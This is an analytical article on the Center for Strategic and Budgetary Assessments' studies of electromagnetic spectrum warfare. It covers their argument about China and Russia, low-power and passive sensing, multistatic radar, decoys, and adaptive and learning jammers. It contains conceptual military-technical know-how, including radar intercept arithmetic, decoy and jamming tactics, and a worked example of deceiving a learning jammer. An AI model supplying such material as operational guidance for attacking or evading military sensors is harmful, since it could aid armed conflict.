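# The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments on electromagnetic spectrum warfare and automated battle management

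## The CSBA studies and their argument about China and Russia

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) is a defense research institute in Washington, DC. Between 2015 and 2019 its researchers wrote two studies of how armed forces fight over the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio waves, microwaves, infrared, visible light and other radiation that radios, radars, jammers and many sensors use. They argued that the United States had lost much of its lead in this field since the end of the Cold War, and would not regain it by building a better system each time China or Russia fielded a new jammer. They recommended that US forces instead transmit less, change their use of the spectrum faster than an enemy can follow, and leave much of the coordination to software.

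### The institute and the two studies

CSBA says it began in 1983 as the Defense Budget Project, which analyzed the Reagan-era military build-up. Andrew Krepinevich reorganized it under its present name in 1995 and added strategy and future warfare to its budget work. He had served in the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment, which compared the United States with its rivals over decades rather than budget cycles. CSBA stayed close to that office and its founding director, Andrew Marshall. From the early 2000s, CSBA warned that China was buying missiles and sensors to keep US forces out of the western Pacific. Few in Washington then saw this as a serious problem.

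CSBA publishes a list of its sponsors over the past five years. It includes many arms makers (among them Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, BAE Systems and L3Harris), the US Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the defense ministries of Japan, Taiwan, Australia and Britain, as well as private foundations such as the Carnegie Corporation and Smith Richardson. The list covers years after the spectrum studies came out, so it does not show who paid for them, but the 2019 study names a contract with the Defense Technical Information Center, a Defense Department office. The sponsors' interests are mixed. The 2019 study criticizes two big jamming programs as not ambitious enough, one built by RTX and the other by Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. But the same firms would compete for whatever replaced those programs, and the study praises several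 DARPA projects.

Clark and Gunzinger (2015) published the first study, *Winning The Airwaves*, in December 2015. Bryan Clark is a former submarine officer and Mark Gunzinger is a retired Air Force colonel. They argued that the Defense Department had stopped investing seriously in the field after the Soviet Union collapsed, and that the American advantage "may in fact no longer exist". They divided a century of spectrum warfare into three phases and urged the United States to be the first to move into a low-power style of fighting. Their revised version, *Winning the Airwaves* (Clark and Gunzinger, 2017), kept the same thesis but added the steps the Defense Department had taken in the meantime and a new map of China's sensors and missiles.

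The second study, *Winning the Invisible War* (Clark, McNamara and Walton 2019), is based on a report to Congress. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, part of the yearly legislation that sets US military policy, Congress told the Defense Department to commission an outside assessment of its electronic warfare plans. CSBA did the assessment and released the public study on November 20, 2019. Some of the study's judgments about American shortcomings rest on another CSBA paper, by Clark and McNamara, that the Defense Department provides only on request, so those judgments are hard for an outsider to check.

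Clark left CSBA that year. He now directs a center on defense concepts and technology at Hudson Institute, another Washington research institute, according to his staff biography there, *Bryan Clark*. His current tie to CSBA is unclear, because CSBA's *Staff* page does not list him but the video page for its *Winning The Airwaves* still lists him as a non-resident senior fellow. The staff page lists Whitney McNamara as a non-resident senior fellow.

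### A radar, a jammer and a receiver

One encounter can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A destroyer approaches a defended coast with its radar on. The radar sends out pulses and times the echoes to find aircraft and missiles. An enemy aircraft carries a jammer, which hides the echoes in noise or sends back false ones. A receiver on the coast detects the destroyer's pulses and works out where they come from, without transmitting anything itself.

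Electronic warfare has three branches, which Clark and Gunzinger define using US military doctrine. The jamming is electronic attack, which also includes deceiving or physically damaging an enemy's electronics. If the destroyer's crew shift their radar to a frequency the jammer does not reach, they are practicing electronic protection. The receiver on the coast is used for electronic support, which means searching for emissions, identifying them and locating their source.

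Electromagnetic spectrum operations is the wider term, which also covers the radar's own search and the radio link the destroyer uses to report what it sees. If the destroyer turns on its own jammer, someone also has to keep it from blinding the destroyer's radar or a friendly ship's receiver. Electromagnetic battle management is the planning and direction of all this during a fight.

The destroyer's radar reveals the ship at long range, because a pulse has to travel only one way to reach a listener but must go out and back to be useful to the ship. If the crew switch the radar off, they may not see the missile. This problem recurs throughout both studies.

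### The case against a list of gaps

Congress had asked, among other things, for recommendations on "closing technical, policy, or resource gaps". Clark and colleagues chose not to organize their study around gaps. In the Pentagon's ordinary procedure, planners take a future scenario, ask where US forces would fall short against the expected threat, and turn each shortfall into a requirement for new equipment. Clark and colleagues object that this procedure relies on guesses about how the enemy will fight and carries today's American tactics into a future where they may not apply. It also produces a long list of requirements, each answering one enemy system, so the enemy determines what the United States works on. They estimate that the Defense Department might need a decade or more to fill the gaps, while China and Russia would continue to advance.

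Clark and colleagues point to the budget as evidence. For fiscal 2020 the president asked Congress for $10.1 billion for electronic warfare, about the scale of the F-35 fighter program. The request raised research funding 9.7 percent over the previous year and procurement funding 7.1 percent. But the plans beyond 2020 had research funding falling for several years while procurement funding kept rising to 2024, concentrated in a few programs tied to particular aircraft and ships. The main ones were the Next Generation Jammer, a pod for the Navy's jamming aircraft, and improvements to the SLQ-32, which protects warships from missiles. They regard both as better versions of what the Navy already had, built to make the next move in the same competition.

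They would rather measure superiority, meaning whether a force can use the spectrum, and deny it to the enemy, in a chosen area for a chosen time. In one of their examples, an enemy fields a new air defense radar that the existing long-range jammer cannot blind. A gap analysis would lead planners to seek a better jammer. An analysis of the whole mission might show that they don't need one, because aircraft flying with their own transmitters off, cheap throwaway jammers sent in close, and missiles fired from a distance would together keep the radar from targeting anyone. Naval planners already think this way about submarines. It matters little to them whether a given destroyer can sink a given submarine, since sonar arrays and aircraft will probably counter it.

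The argument about time is the most persuasive. If a rival can change its jammers faster than the Pentagon can buy countermeasures, buying them is a losing strategy at almost any budget. The argument about money is weaker, because Clark and colleagues expected debt and social programs to keep defense funding flat or reduce it, and the US defense budget has since grown in dollar terms. Their distinction between upgrades and real change is also less clear than they suggest. They report elsewhere in the study that software able to adapt to enemy signals was already entering service in new versions of existing jammers. Some gaps also need immediate fixes, since a missile with a new seeker can hit a ship even if the fleet has general superiority. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would leave some individual threats unanswered, and they would keep the old procedure for carriers,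 bombers and nuclear submarines.

Clark and colleagues replace the gap list with net assessment, the method of Marshall's office, which compares rivals' doctrine and trends and looks for differences that one side can use and that would take the other a lot of time or money to change. They find ten such differences. They write off some, such as Beijing's steering of Chinese companies toward military work, which Washington cannot stop. They think the Pentagon neglects others, above all its allies, whose territory is close enough to China and Russia for US forces to listen and jam from there in peacetime. The Chinese and Russian militaries rely on officers for technical expertise, while the US military relies on long-serving enlisted specialists, but this difference doesn't matter much because both arrangements seem to work. The argument rests mainly on a difference in how the two sides plan.

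### Why Chinese planning is the target

CSBA argues that China and Russia expect to fight near home, so they can install their sensors and decide how to use the spectrum in advance. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, also plans whole operations centrally, by agreement among commanders. In CSBA's view, a force built around such plans adjusts slowly once the fighting starts. If US forces kept changing their makeup, positions and emissions, the PLA would face situations it had not planned for. Chinese leaders, foreseeing this, would lose confidence in their plans and be less likely to start a war.

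Clark and Gunzinger's argument about geography is sound. A defender on its own soil can build low-frequency radars, which have a long range but need antennas too large for most ships or any fighter. It can spread receivers along a coast and connect them by cable, which is very hard to jam. It can also study the local background of radio signals for years, so that reflections off an incoming ship or aircraft stand out. The visiting force has smaller radars, no cables and less knowledge of the area. Longer-range missiles add to this disadvantage by keeping US forces farther away, so their radars and jammers need more power and are easier to detect. Clark and Gunzinger put the range of Russia's S-400 air defense missile, which China has bought, at about 200 nautical miles, and some Chinese ballistic missiles fly more than 1,000.

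A fixed network is vulnerable because anyone can find out where it is. In one scenario Clark and colleagues describe, a US submarine disables an over-the-horizon radar by attacking its power supply with a microwave weapon. The home advantage also shrinks with distance. They note that China's 2019 defense white paper gave more attention to interests abroad, though Chinese spending still favored the nearby seas.

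Their account of how the PLA would fight centers on System Destruction Warfare, which aims to paralyze an enemy force by breaking the connections that let it work as a whole, rather than by destroying its ships and aircraft one by one. About two years later, on From the Crows' Nest, a podcast of the electronic warfare association known as the Old Crows, Clark gave as examples of targets Link 16, the radio network over which US and allied forces share what they see, and the E-2 and E-3 radar aircraft that hold such networks together.

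To do this, the PLA assembles its own units into systems, each with a job such as reconnaissance or strike. It designs most of these systems well before any conflict. Commanders study the situation, compare courses of action, agree on one, and have their staffs write the plan. The plan includes "branches", alternatives in case events go differently, and "sequels", the operations to follow. People and machines then carry it out. If the plan has to change in a way it doesn't cover, the staffs plan again and the commanders have to agree again, which is where Clark and colleagues expect the delay.

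Much of this comes from a 2018 RAND Corporation study by Jeff Engstrom, alongside US intelligence assessments and other work on Chinese doctrine. These sources are decent evidence of how the PLA plans to fight, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave under pressure, because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Peacetime exercises help only a little. Clark and colleagues list several in which Chinese units regularly jam one another's radios, sensors and satellite navigation. In one, a base of China's information warfare force faced a mix of ground, air and rocket units. The opposing side used Chinese equipment, and Clark and colleagues could not say what tactics it used. So outsiders don't know whether these units practice against an enemy that surprises them, which is the most important open question for the argument.

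The study also contains some evidence against its own argument. It reports that the PLA experiments with electronic warfare more than the US military does, on well-instrumented ranges, and presents this as part of deliberate planning, a way to agree on the best tactics beforehand. That may be right, but a force that experiments a lot will also have more branches in its plans, and American unpredictability helps only when US forces do something that none of those branches covers. On the podcast, Clark credited China with adapting its systems "relatively quickly over time" because it can draw on civilian industry, but he called its way of developing concepts rigid. These can both be true if China adapts quickly over years but slowly over hours. The argument requires only the slowness over hours, but then any surprise US forces achieve may work for just one campaign, or one week of it, before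 Chinese engineers catch up.

The study's account of China's command structure is partly out of date. In 2019 most of the PLA's strategic space, cyber and electronic warfare units belonged to the Strategic Support Force, which China had set up in a reorganization that began in 2015. The regular services still trained and equipped frontline electronic warfare units, and regional theater commanders directed those units once deployed. Clark and colleagues thought the United States might be able to exploit this three-way division of command. In April 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force. An Aerospace Force and a Cyberspace Force took over its two main branches, and a new Information Support Force took charge of the military's networks. All three report directly to the Central Military Commission, China's top military command body.

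Any plan based on the old organization chart would need to be revised. The broader claim about slow, consensual planning does not depend on that chart, and the reorganization does little to support it. Removing an intermediate headquarters puts more units directly under the center, which fits the picture of a centralized military, but it could also make decisions faster.

### Artificial intelligence and the missing wargames

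The 2019 white paper said that war was becoming "intelligentized", meaning that armed forces would use artificial intelligence to plan and act faster. Clark and colleagues think Chinese leaders probably see AI as a way for senior commanders to write better plans for the people and machines below them to execute. If so, they write, AI "may magnify" the PLA's rigidity by reinforcing central control. Some American thinkers, by contrast, want AI to help junior commanders act on their own.

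Clark and colleagues offer this as a possibility, and it should be treated as one. In their account, central control is slow because staffs need time to replan and commanders need time to agree. Software can speed up the planning, however, and a centralized force that can replan in minutes may be harder to confuse than a decentralized one whose parts have lost touch with each other. The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on the Chinese military described a newer PLA concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI and large-scale data analysis would quickly find the weak points of the US force so that Chinese units from several services could strike them together. The concept is an ambition and doesn't prove that the PLA can do this, but its main aim is speed, and the 2019 argument by Clark and colleagues depended on the PLA being slow.

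CSBA's reasoning about American commanders weakens its argument about China and Russia. It reasonably says that neither style of command is simply better, since planning ahead allows more careful analysis and delegation allows more improvisation. It then argues that good planning software would give a junior US officer both advantages. It is hard to see why such software could not also give commanders who plan ahead some of the benefits of improvising.

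The study infers the Chinese weakness from doctrine, and the American advantage it describes was still mostly a proposal. US doctrine tells junior officers to use their own judgment when they lose contact with their superiors. Clark and colleagues doubt that this surprises an enemy much in practice, because officers without planning staffs or tools fall back on habit and doctrine, which an enemy can study. They add that the US military has too few ships and aircraft to keep recombining them, since each is large, expensive and in need of protection. They would replace a small share of these with cheaper and simpler units, many of them unmanned, and let commanders direct whichever forces they could still communicate with. As of 2019, the Defense Department had not fielded the battle management software such a force would need to coordinate its use of the spectrum during operations.

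The last step in the argument, that a harder military problem would make Chinese leaders less confident, has the least support. Net assessments often use wargames to test plans against each other and to judge how leaders on each side would perceive the result. CSBA says in a footnote to the 2019 study that it ran out of time for this and left scenario analysis to a later effort. It published wargames on a related command concept in 2020, but the 2019 study's theory about what would worry Chinese commanders was developed without having anyone play their role. Even if the theory is correct, leaders who doubt their plan may either postpone the war or attack early, before US forces have spread out and become hard to predict.

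### Why the argument fits Russia less well

Russia shares the geography, and in the regions that matter most to it, such as the one facing the Baltic states, it tries to build the same kind of fixed network. Its planning habits differ from China's. Clark and colleagues describe a military that delegates more authority than the PLA, tries out new methods during operations in Syria and Ukraine, and shares the lessons. The weaknesses they find in Russian electronic warfare are more ordinary. Most of the equipment does one job in a narrow band of frequencies, and much of it is updated Soviet design. Ships and aircraft lag behind the army. About a quarter of the specialists are conscripts, who leave before they get good at the work.

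Clark acknowledged on From the Crows' Nest that greater agility gives the United States an edge over a rigid opponent, but that Russia also improvises, so US forces would mostly be competing with it at the same skill and would have to trust that their technology was better. That is close to the system-against-system contest that the study advises the Pentagon to leave. Russian units have also had much more practice since the full-scale war in Ukraine began in 2022.

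## Finding the enemy without transmitting

CSBA proposes that forces start by finding the enemy while transmitting little or nothing, rather than countering each new jammer. Clark and Gunzinger call this approach "low-to-no power" warfare and present it as the latest phase of a contest that began with the first military radios.

### Three phases

In the First World War, armies and navies used radios to direct troops and gunfire, and their enemies used direction-finding antennas to locate the radios and listen in. Jamming was rare because early sets tuned so coarsely that a jammer also blocked its own side's signals. Listening was also usually more useful than jamming, because armies moved at walking pace and there was time to act on an overheard message.

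From the Second World War on, jamming made more sense than listening against aircraft, because a bomber flying at several hundred knots was usually gone before anyone could turn a bearing on its radio into an interception. Germany guided its bombers to British factories with radio beams, and in 1940 the British answered with false beams. Listening remained useful at sea, where ships and submarines moved at about 10 knots, and the Allies steered convoys around U-boats whose radio traffic they had located. The jamming contest became very expensive. Toward the end of the Vietnam War, half to three quarters of the aircraft in an American strike were there to suppress air defenses. Even so, losses reached about 2 percent per strike, a rate at which a force would lose a quarter of its aircraft in 15 missions.

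The third phase set stealth against low-power networks. In the 1970s DARPA developed a test aircraft, Have Blue, whose shape reflected little energy back to a radar. The F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber followed. A stealthy aircraft can use a weaker jammer because it has a smaller echo to hide. After the Cold War the Pentagon ended production early, at 21 B-2s and three stealthy destroyers, and kept improving its older, high-power radars and jammers. Clark (2021) warned in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Regaining EMS Superiority Through New Technologies*, that artificial intelligence would not solve the problem with such equipment, because a powerful search radar is easy to find even with clever controls.

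The phases overlap, as the U-boat example shows. Jamming displaced listening when targets began to move faster than people could process bearings. Clark and Gunzinger argue for listening again on the grounds that computers can now process bearings in time.

### Why a radar gives itself away

A radar pulse spreads as it travels, so the power that reaches a target falls with the square of the range. The echo spreads again on the way back, so the power that returns to the radar falls with the fourth power of the range.

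Let P be the transmitted power, λ the wavelength and R the range. The gain of an antenna is how strongly it favors one direction: Gt for the radar's transmitting antenna, Gr for its receiving antenna and Gi for a listening antenna on the target. The target's radar cross section, σ, measures how much energy it reflects. Then:

Power at the target's receiver = P × Gt × Gi × λ² / (4πR)²

Power back at the radar = P × Gt × Gr × λ² × σ / ((4π)³ × R⁴)

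Dividing the first by the second cancels most of the terms:

Ratio = (Gi / Gr) × 4πR² / σ

For example, an aircraft with a radar cross section of 10 square meters might be 100 kilometers from a radar whose antenna has a gain of 1,000. If the aircraft's listening antenna favors no direction (Gi = 1), the aircraft receives about 12.6 million times as much power from the radar's signal as the radar receives from the echo.

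Lowering a radar's power shortens the range at which an enemy can intercept its signal more than the range at which it can detect targets, because intercept range varies with the square root of transmitted power and detection range with the fourth root. If a radar can detect targets at 100 kilometers and be intercepted at 400, cutting its power sixteenfold reduces those ranges to 50 and 100 kilometers. The same relationship hurts a force that enemy missiles push back, because at twice the distance its radar needs sixteen times the power to get the same echo. CSBA would rather send small, quiet sensors close to the enemy.

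However, the ratio overstates the listener's advantage. A radar has an exact copy of its own pulse, so it can compare incoming energy with that copy and add up many echoes in step, which makes the signal grow faster than the noise. A listener who doesn't know the pulse must usually monitor a wider band, which lets in more noise. *Mode Selection in Cognitive Radar Networks* (2023) therefore includes the listener's bandwidth and internal noise in its formula for maximum intercept range, as well as the power the radar sends in the listener's direction.

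Suppose that knowing the pulse gives the radar a factor of 10,000. The listener's advantage at 100 kilometers then drops to a factor of about 1,260. That advantage is proportional to the square of the range, so it disappears at about 2.8 kilometers. Quiet radar is therefore much easier to achieve for short-range work than for searching a wide area.

Clark and Gunzinger distinguish two kinds of quiet signal. A signal with a low probability of detection has its power, direction and beam width set so that only the intended receiver picks it up. An enemy may pick up a signal with a low probability of intercept, but the signal's design keeps the enemy's processors from recognizing or analyzing it. Listeners have countermeasures. For example, *Sensing Security Oriented OFDM-ISAC Against Multi-Intercept Threats* (2025) models an aircraft that looks for both raw power and the repeating patterns that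 artificial signals contain.

One newer radar design gives each element of an antenna array a slightly different frequency, so the power at any one place rises and falls. The review *Frequency Diverse Arrays* (2026) gives an example in which the signal exceeds a listener's detection threshold only about 9 percent of the time, too intermittently for the listener to add it up reliably. The design requires much more computation.

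### Listening from several places

The quietest way to find an enemy is to listen for his transmissions. One receiver with a directional antenna gives a bearing, and two receivers some distance apart give bearings that cross at the transmitter. At 100 kilometers, an error of one degree moves a bearing line sideways by about 1.7 kilometers. That is accurate enough to start a search but not to aim most weapons. More receivers improve the accuracy.

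A moving receiver can also use the Doppler effect to locate a transmitter. As an aircraft flies past a transmitter, the frequency it receives drops, like the pitch of a passing siren. The size of the shift depends on the angle between the aircraft's path and the direction of the transmitter, so a series of measurements narrows down the location. As of 2017, the US Navy was developing tactics for its EA-18G jamming aircraft to locate emitters passively, alone or with other aircraft. The EA-18G would send the location over Link 16 to an E-2D radar aircraft, which would relay it to ships armed with long-range missiles.

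Civilian researchers have measured how well this can work with cooperative signals. In *Multi-UE Identification and Localization in LAWN via an Autonomous Non-Serving UAV* (2025), a drone located mobile phones from their transmissions over 22 flights. It never confused one phone with another, and in one case the errors stayed below 10 meters. But phones, unlike hostile radars, transmit in a published format. In Ukraine, the makers of a small receiver say it lets drone operators watch Russian drones' video feeds in real time (Livingstone, 2026, *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time*).

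None of these methods can find a target that isn't transmitting. According to *Mode Selection and Target Classification in Cognitive Radar Networks* (2023), the target must be in range and transmitting while the receiver is listening. A drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable needs no radio link. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Polish-Ukrainian startup develops radar to track elusive, low-flying drones* that a startup is developing a radar to find such drones. To find air defense radars that stay off until another sensor alerts them, Clark and Gunzinger suggest sending decoys that look like worthwhile targets. Passive receivers then locate the radars when they switch on.

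### Using someone else's transmitter

Multistatic radar detects silent targets by putting the transmitter and the receivers in different places. A cheap drone might illuminate an area while ships and aircraft pick up the echoes. The enemy can find and destroy the drone, but the receivers stay hidden.

Each receiver measures how long the signal took to travel from the transmitter to the target and then to the receiver. That time gives the total path length, which places the target somewhere on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with the transmitter and receiver at its focal points. Ellipsoids from several receivers cross at the target. In a model from *Adaptive 5G Resource Allocation for Multistatic ISAC-Based UAV Detection and Tracking* (2026), a longer known signal made multistatic location much more accurate but helped a single radar only modestly, because errors in measuring angle from one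 place still limited its accuracy.

The method depends on accurate clocks. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in a receiver's clock makes the measured path length wrong by 300 meters. Satellite navigation can provide a common time, but an enemy is likely to jam it. In *Multistatic Radar Performance in the Presence of Distributed Wireless Synchronization*, Bondada, Jakubisin and Buehrer (2025) simulated radar stations that synchronize by exchanging radio signals. With well-chosen settings, the network outperformed a single radar. But the stations must transmit to synchronize, which gives up some of the secrecy.

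Locating the target also requires knowing the receivers' positions. *UW-OCDM for Low-Altitude UAV Communication and Cooperative Sensing* (2026) notes that accuracy depends on where the stations are relative to the target. If the ellipsoids cross at a shallow angle, a small timing error becomes a large position error.

Passive radar needs no transmitter of its own because it uses television, radio or mobile phone signals that are already in the air. One channel records the broadcast directly, and another records faint echoes of it. A computer then shifts the direct copy in time and frequency until it matches an echo. The time shift gives the extra distance the echo traveled, and the frequency shift shows how the target is moving. *Doppler-Based Multistatic Drone Tracking via Cellular Downlink Signals* (2025) describes a design that tracks drones from the frequency shifts alone.

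The operators must know the local transmitters well. Clark and Gunzinger say accurate positions would require intelligence gathering before a war as well as live measurements of signals and weather. Relying on local transmitters is a serious problem for an American force off the Chinese coast, because the open ocean has few broadcast towers and the nearest ones on land may belong to the enemy, who can switch them off.

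Lasers are the third option. A laser scanned across a target produces an echo, as radar does, and can give a more detailed image. Its beam is very narrow and lacks side lobes, the weaker stray beams around a radio antenna's main beam that often let an enemy detect a radar. A laser can also work multistatically, with separate optical receivers picking up the reflections. But the narrow beam makes it slow to search a large area, and cloud can block it, so lasers are better suited to examining something another sensor has already found.

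### From weak measurements to a target

Most of these methods produce many poor measurements instead of one good one, and software has to combine them. *Vehicle and UAV Detection and Tracking with LTE Downlink Reference Signals* (2026) simulated a suburb where a single passive link using mobile phone signals detected a moving vehicle in only 23 to 33 percent of opportunities, depending on whether the phone or the base station was the receiver.

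Combining the raw signals before deciding whether a target is present can help a great deal. *Fuse-then-Detect for Passive UAV Localization Using Multi-UE 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) did this with transmissions from several phones. It placed a drone within 10 meters in 50.7 percent of 140 trials, while none of the methods it was compared with exceeded 3 percent. The drone was only about 53 meters away, though. In 117 of the trials, the first search found a candidate close to the drone, but a false target, or "ghost", often scored higher after refinement. To rule out ghosts, the paper suggests looking for the distinctive flicker of rotor blades or checking whether a candidate moves along a continuous track.

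Passive location is worth automating because it has to be fast. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second moves 2.5 kilometers in ten seconds, so a late position is useless for aiming. Much of the work is ordinary signal processing and doesn't need machine learning. At Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, passive sensors take bearings on drones' control links and software merges them into a single picture, according to Army Recognition's *AeroVironment deploys inner Golden Dome counter drone layer at Grand Forks*.

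The receivers also have to share their measurements over links that an enemy can jam or detect. Clark and colleagues concede that networking makes a force more vulnerable to jamming and detection. They would limit each network to the units a commander can still reach and give every system several functions, so that the remaining systems can carry on when some drop out. Sending less data also helps. *Target Detection in Two-Channel Passive Radars with Inter-Receiver Collaboration* (2025) describes a method in which neighboring receivers first combine their measurements, and only some of them report to the center. The method assumes that the broadcaster's type of signal is already known.

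### Decoys and jammers close to the enemy

The main force is easier to hide when the enemy has other targets to look at, so Clark and Gunzinger would send small unmanned boats, aircraft and underwater vehicles ahead of it, some as jammers and some as decoys. The jammers can use low power because they operate close to the enemy. A jammer's signal travels only one way, so a jammer 5 kilometers from an enemy receiver needs 1/1,600 of the power of one at 200 kilometers to produce the same noise. Because these jammers are small and expendable, the force can also risk having them transmit.

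In the Center's illustration, a group of warships crosses contested water with its transmitters off. Jammers around the group raise the background noise, and low-power lasers dazzle optical sensors. Farther south, decoys imitate the signals the enemy expects from American ships. The enemy sees a noisy patch in one place and what looks like a fleet in another. It may fire at the decoys or delay while it works out which is real.

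A noisy patch is still a clue, however, and an enemy with many sensors can compare their readings. Clark and Gunzinger warn that poorly coordinated decoys would let the enemy work out where the real ships are. If cables link the enemy's sensors, US forces would have to fool each one separately. They also judged that the American decoys of 2017 lacked the agility and data links to keep up a convincing deception. Their scenario illustrates an idea and is not backed by a trial.

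### What forces have fielded

Passive radar has moved beyond the laboratory. Janes' *Hensoldt launches new passive deployable radar* describes Twinvis, a German system that can track up to 200 aircraft or drones within 250 kilometers. According to its maker, HENSOLDT (2026), Twinvis fed its air picture over Link 16 into the command system of a Skynex air defense battery at the German Air Force exercise Timber Express 2026. The company called the tracking excellent but gave no error or detection rates. In November 2026, BAE Systems unveiled a passive radar that fits in an SUV (Singsit, 2026, *BAE Systems unveils SUV-portable passive radar to track aerial threats*). The same month, the Finnish company Kelluu announced an airship with a passive radar to detect drones along NATO's eastern front (Cazalet, 2026, *HALO*).

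The main American example is the Army Long-Range Persistent Surveillance system, or ALPS. In 2018 the Army showed that it could connect ALPS to its air defense command network, as Defence Blog reported, and the next year it was sending prototypes to commands in the Pacific, Europe and the Middle East. In April 2026 the general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned U.S. missile shield, showed an ALPS system to reporters at Fort Story, Virginia, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No longer theoretical’* (2026).

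Eight years after that demonstration, ALPS was still a prototype. Army Recognition's *US Army deploys first Golden Dome ALPS surveillance system to track drones* found no published figures for its range or accuracy. The article describes ALPS in one place as detecting a target's own emissions and in another as using reflected signals, but only reflected signals would reveal a cruise missile that isn't transmitting. The site should produce good evidence of how well ALPS works, since the Army can compare its tracks with those of active radars nearby.

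Most of these systems defend home or allied territory, where there are plenty of civilian signals and there is time to study them. They support CSBA's claim that passive sensing works, but they are much weaker evidence that a visiting fleet could do it. Clark and colleagues would make up for the fleet's disadvantage with allied bases and large numbers of unmanned receivers.

### The radars that have to stay on

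In contested areas, Clark and colleagues want US forces to use passive or multistatic sensing "almost exclusively". They make an exception for air and missile defense, which needs the range, accuracy and quick response of active radar. This exception is large because it covers the destroyer approaching a defended coast. The Army's air and missile defenses on land also depend on active radar. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* (2026) lists Patriot and a new radar meant to replace its older ones among the main systems on display at Fort Story.

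Clark and colleagues propose a compromise in which passive sensors first find a rough bearing or range, so that the radar can use a narrower beam and only as much power as it needs. This should work well against an aircraft that is using its own radar or radio. But if a missile keeps its seeker off until the last part of its flight, a radio receiver has no signal to detect before then. An infrared sensor might detect the missile's heat in clear weather, but in cloud the ship would have to search with its radar and accept that the enemy can detect its transmissions.

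## Jamming systems that adapt and learn

A ship that has to search with its radar also needs a good jammer, because once a missile's seeker turns on, the crew may have less than a minute to defeat it. CSBA wants that jammer to work even against a seeker whose signal the United States has never recorded.

### Libraries, adaptation and learning

A conventional jammer relies on a threat library, a file that pairs each known enemy signal with a countermeasure. The receiver measures a signal's frequency, pulse length and the gaps between pulses. The software looks for a match, and the jammer transmits the stored response. Clark and Gunzinger call such systems automated. They include jammers with a digital radio frequency memory, which records a radar pulse and replays an altered copy to create a false target. A library works fast, and engineers can test every entry in advance. But it fails against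 a signal that isn't in the file, and many enemy radars will probably use different settings in wartime than in peacetime.

An adaptive jamming system changes its response during a fight, but it chooses only among techniques that engineers have set in advance. If noise fails, for example, it may try false targets. A cognitive system uses machine learning to characterize an unfamiliar signal and to devise or select a response. Clark and Gunzinger treated the two as one category. Clark and colleagues later separated them and expected the adaptive software in newer jammers to develop into cognitive software.

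Clark and Gunzinger describe the operating cycle of such a system. It measures the signals around it, locates their sources, labels each one friendly, threatening or unknown, and records how each behaves. The commander has already given it a prioritized list of tasks. The software identifies the emitters most likely to detect or hinder friendly forces in local conditions, simulates several courses of action, and assigns jobs to the jammers and sensors it controls. In the last and hardest step, it measures the signals again to see whether the enemy's behavior has changed, and revises its choice.

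### Learning without seeing the enemy's screen

A jammer's crew cannot see the enemy's radar screen, so they or their software must judge success from the radar's behavior. If a radar that was tracking an aircraft goes back to searching, the jamming may have broken the track. But the operators may instead have passed the target to another sensor or changed modes for an unrelated reason.

Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, is one way to handle this. In a simple version, the software keeps an estimate, Q, of how often a jamming technique works and corrects it after each attempt:

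Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the attempt appeared to succeed and 0 if it appeared to fail. The learning rate, α, sets how far one result moves the estimate, Q. Suppose Q is 0.5 and α is 0.2. An apparent success raises Q to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.60. If the next attempt appears to fail, Q drops to 0.60 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.48.

A higher α helps the jammer keep up with an enemy who changes tactics, but makes its estimates noisier. At 0.2, old results lose about 90 percent of their weight after ten attempts, but the estimate for a technique that works half the time is typically off by about 0.17. Lowering α to 0.05 cuts that error to about 0.08, but old results then take about 45 attempts to lose as much weight.

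An enemy can corrupt the estimate by pretending that the jamming works. Suppose noise really breaks a radar's track in 20 percent of attempts and false targets break it in 50 percent. In half of the cases where noise fails, the radar's operators stop transmitting as if they had lost the target, while a passive receiver elsewhere keeps following it. The jammer records success in 60 percent of its noise attempts, the real 20 percent plus half of the other 80. Its estimate for noise settles around 0.60, so it stops using false targets, even though they are more effective. More attempts won't correct the estimate, because the enemy's pretense distorts those results too.

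This deception has a drawback for the enemy, since a silent radar collects no measurements. The jamming side can also look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether enemy missiles miss, but that evidence is scarce and comes late.

Hazra and Harshan (2026), in *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers*, tested a similar method for radios. Their jammer transmits on a victim's frequency while monitoring the rest of the network for signs of escape. The victim moves to the frequency of a cooperating user, and the two adjust their power so that the energy on both frequencies looks much as it did before. Hazra and Harshan recorded signals from small software-defined radios indoors, at distances of less than a meter, and trained four kinds of classifier to detect the escape. At allowed false-alarm rates of 20 and 40 percent, the classifiers were right 56 to 60 percent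 of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training them on labeled examples of the method helped little.

The radios transmitted over the air, but the experiment did not include a live contest with a jammer. The victim also needs a helper and a shared secret key. In the main test it transmitted with about 1 percent of the normal energy, which partly explains why it was hard to notice.

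A radar can mislead an observer in a similar way. An enemy who watches how a radar adapts might work out what the radar is optimizing and design countermeasures to match. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) proposes that the radar make small, deliberate departures from its best settings. In numerical examples, these departures confused the observer considerably.

The jammer's target can learn as well. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) models a radio link that starts with no knowledge of the jammer's strategy. The link learns which channel, power and modulation to use while the jammer changes its channels and detection thresholds, and sustains high data rates. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) applies learning to a simulated radar. When both sides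 learn, each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve, so an estimate may be out of date before it becomes accurate.

### Reacting, learning and updating

"Machine speed" can refer to how fast a jammer responds to a signal, how fast it learns which responses work, or how fast engineers can update its software. These speeds differ by many orders of magnitude.

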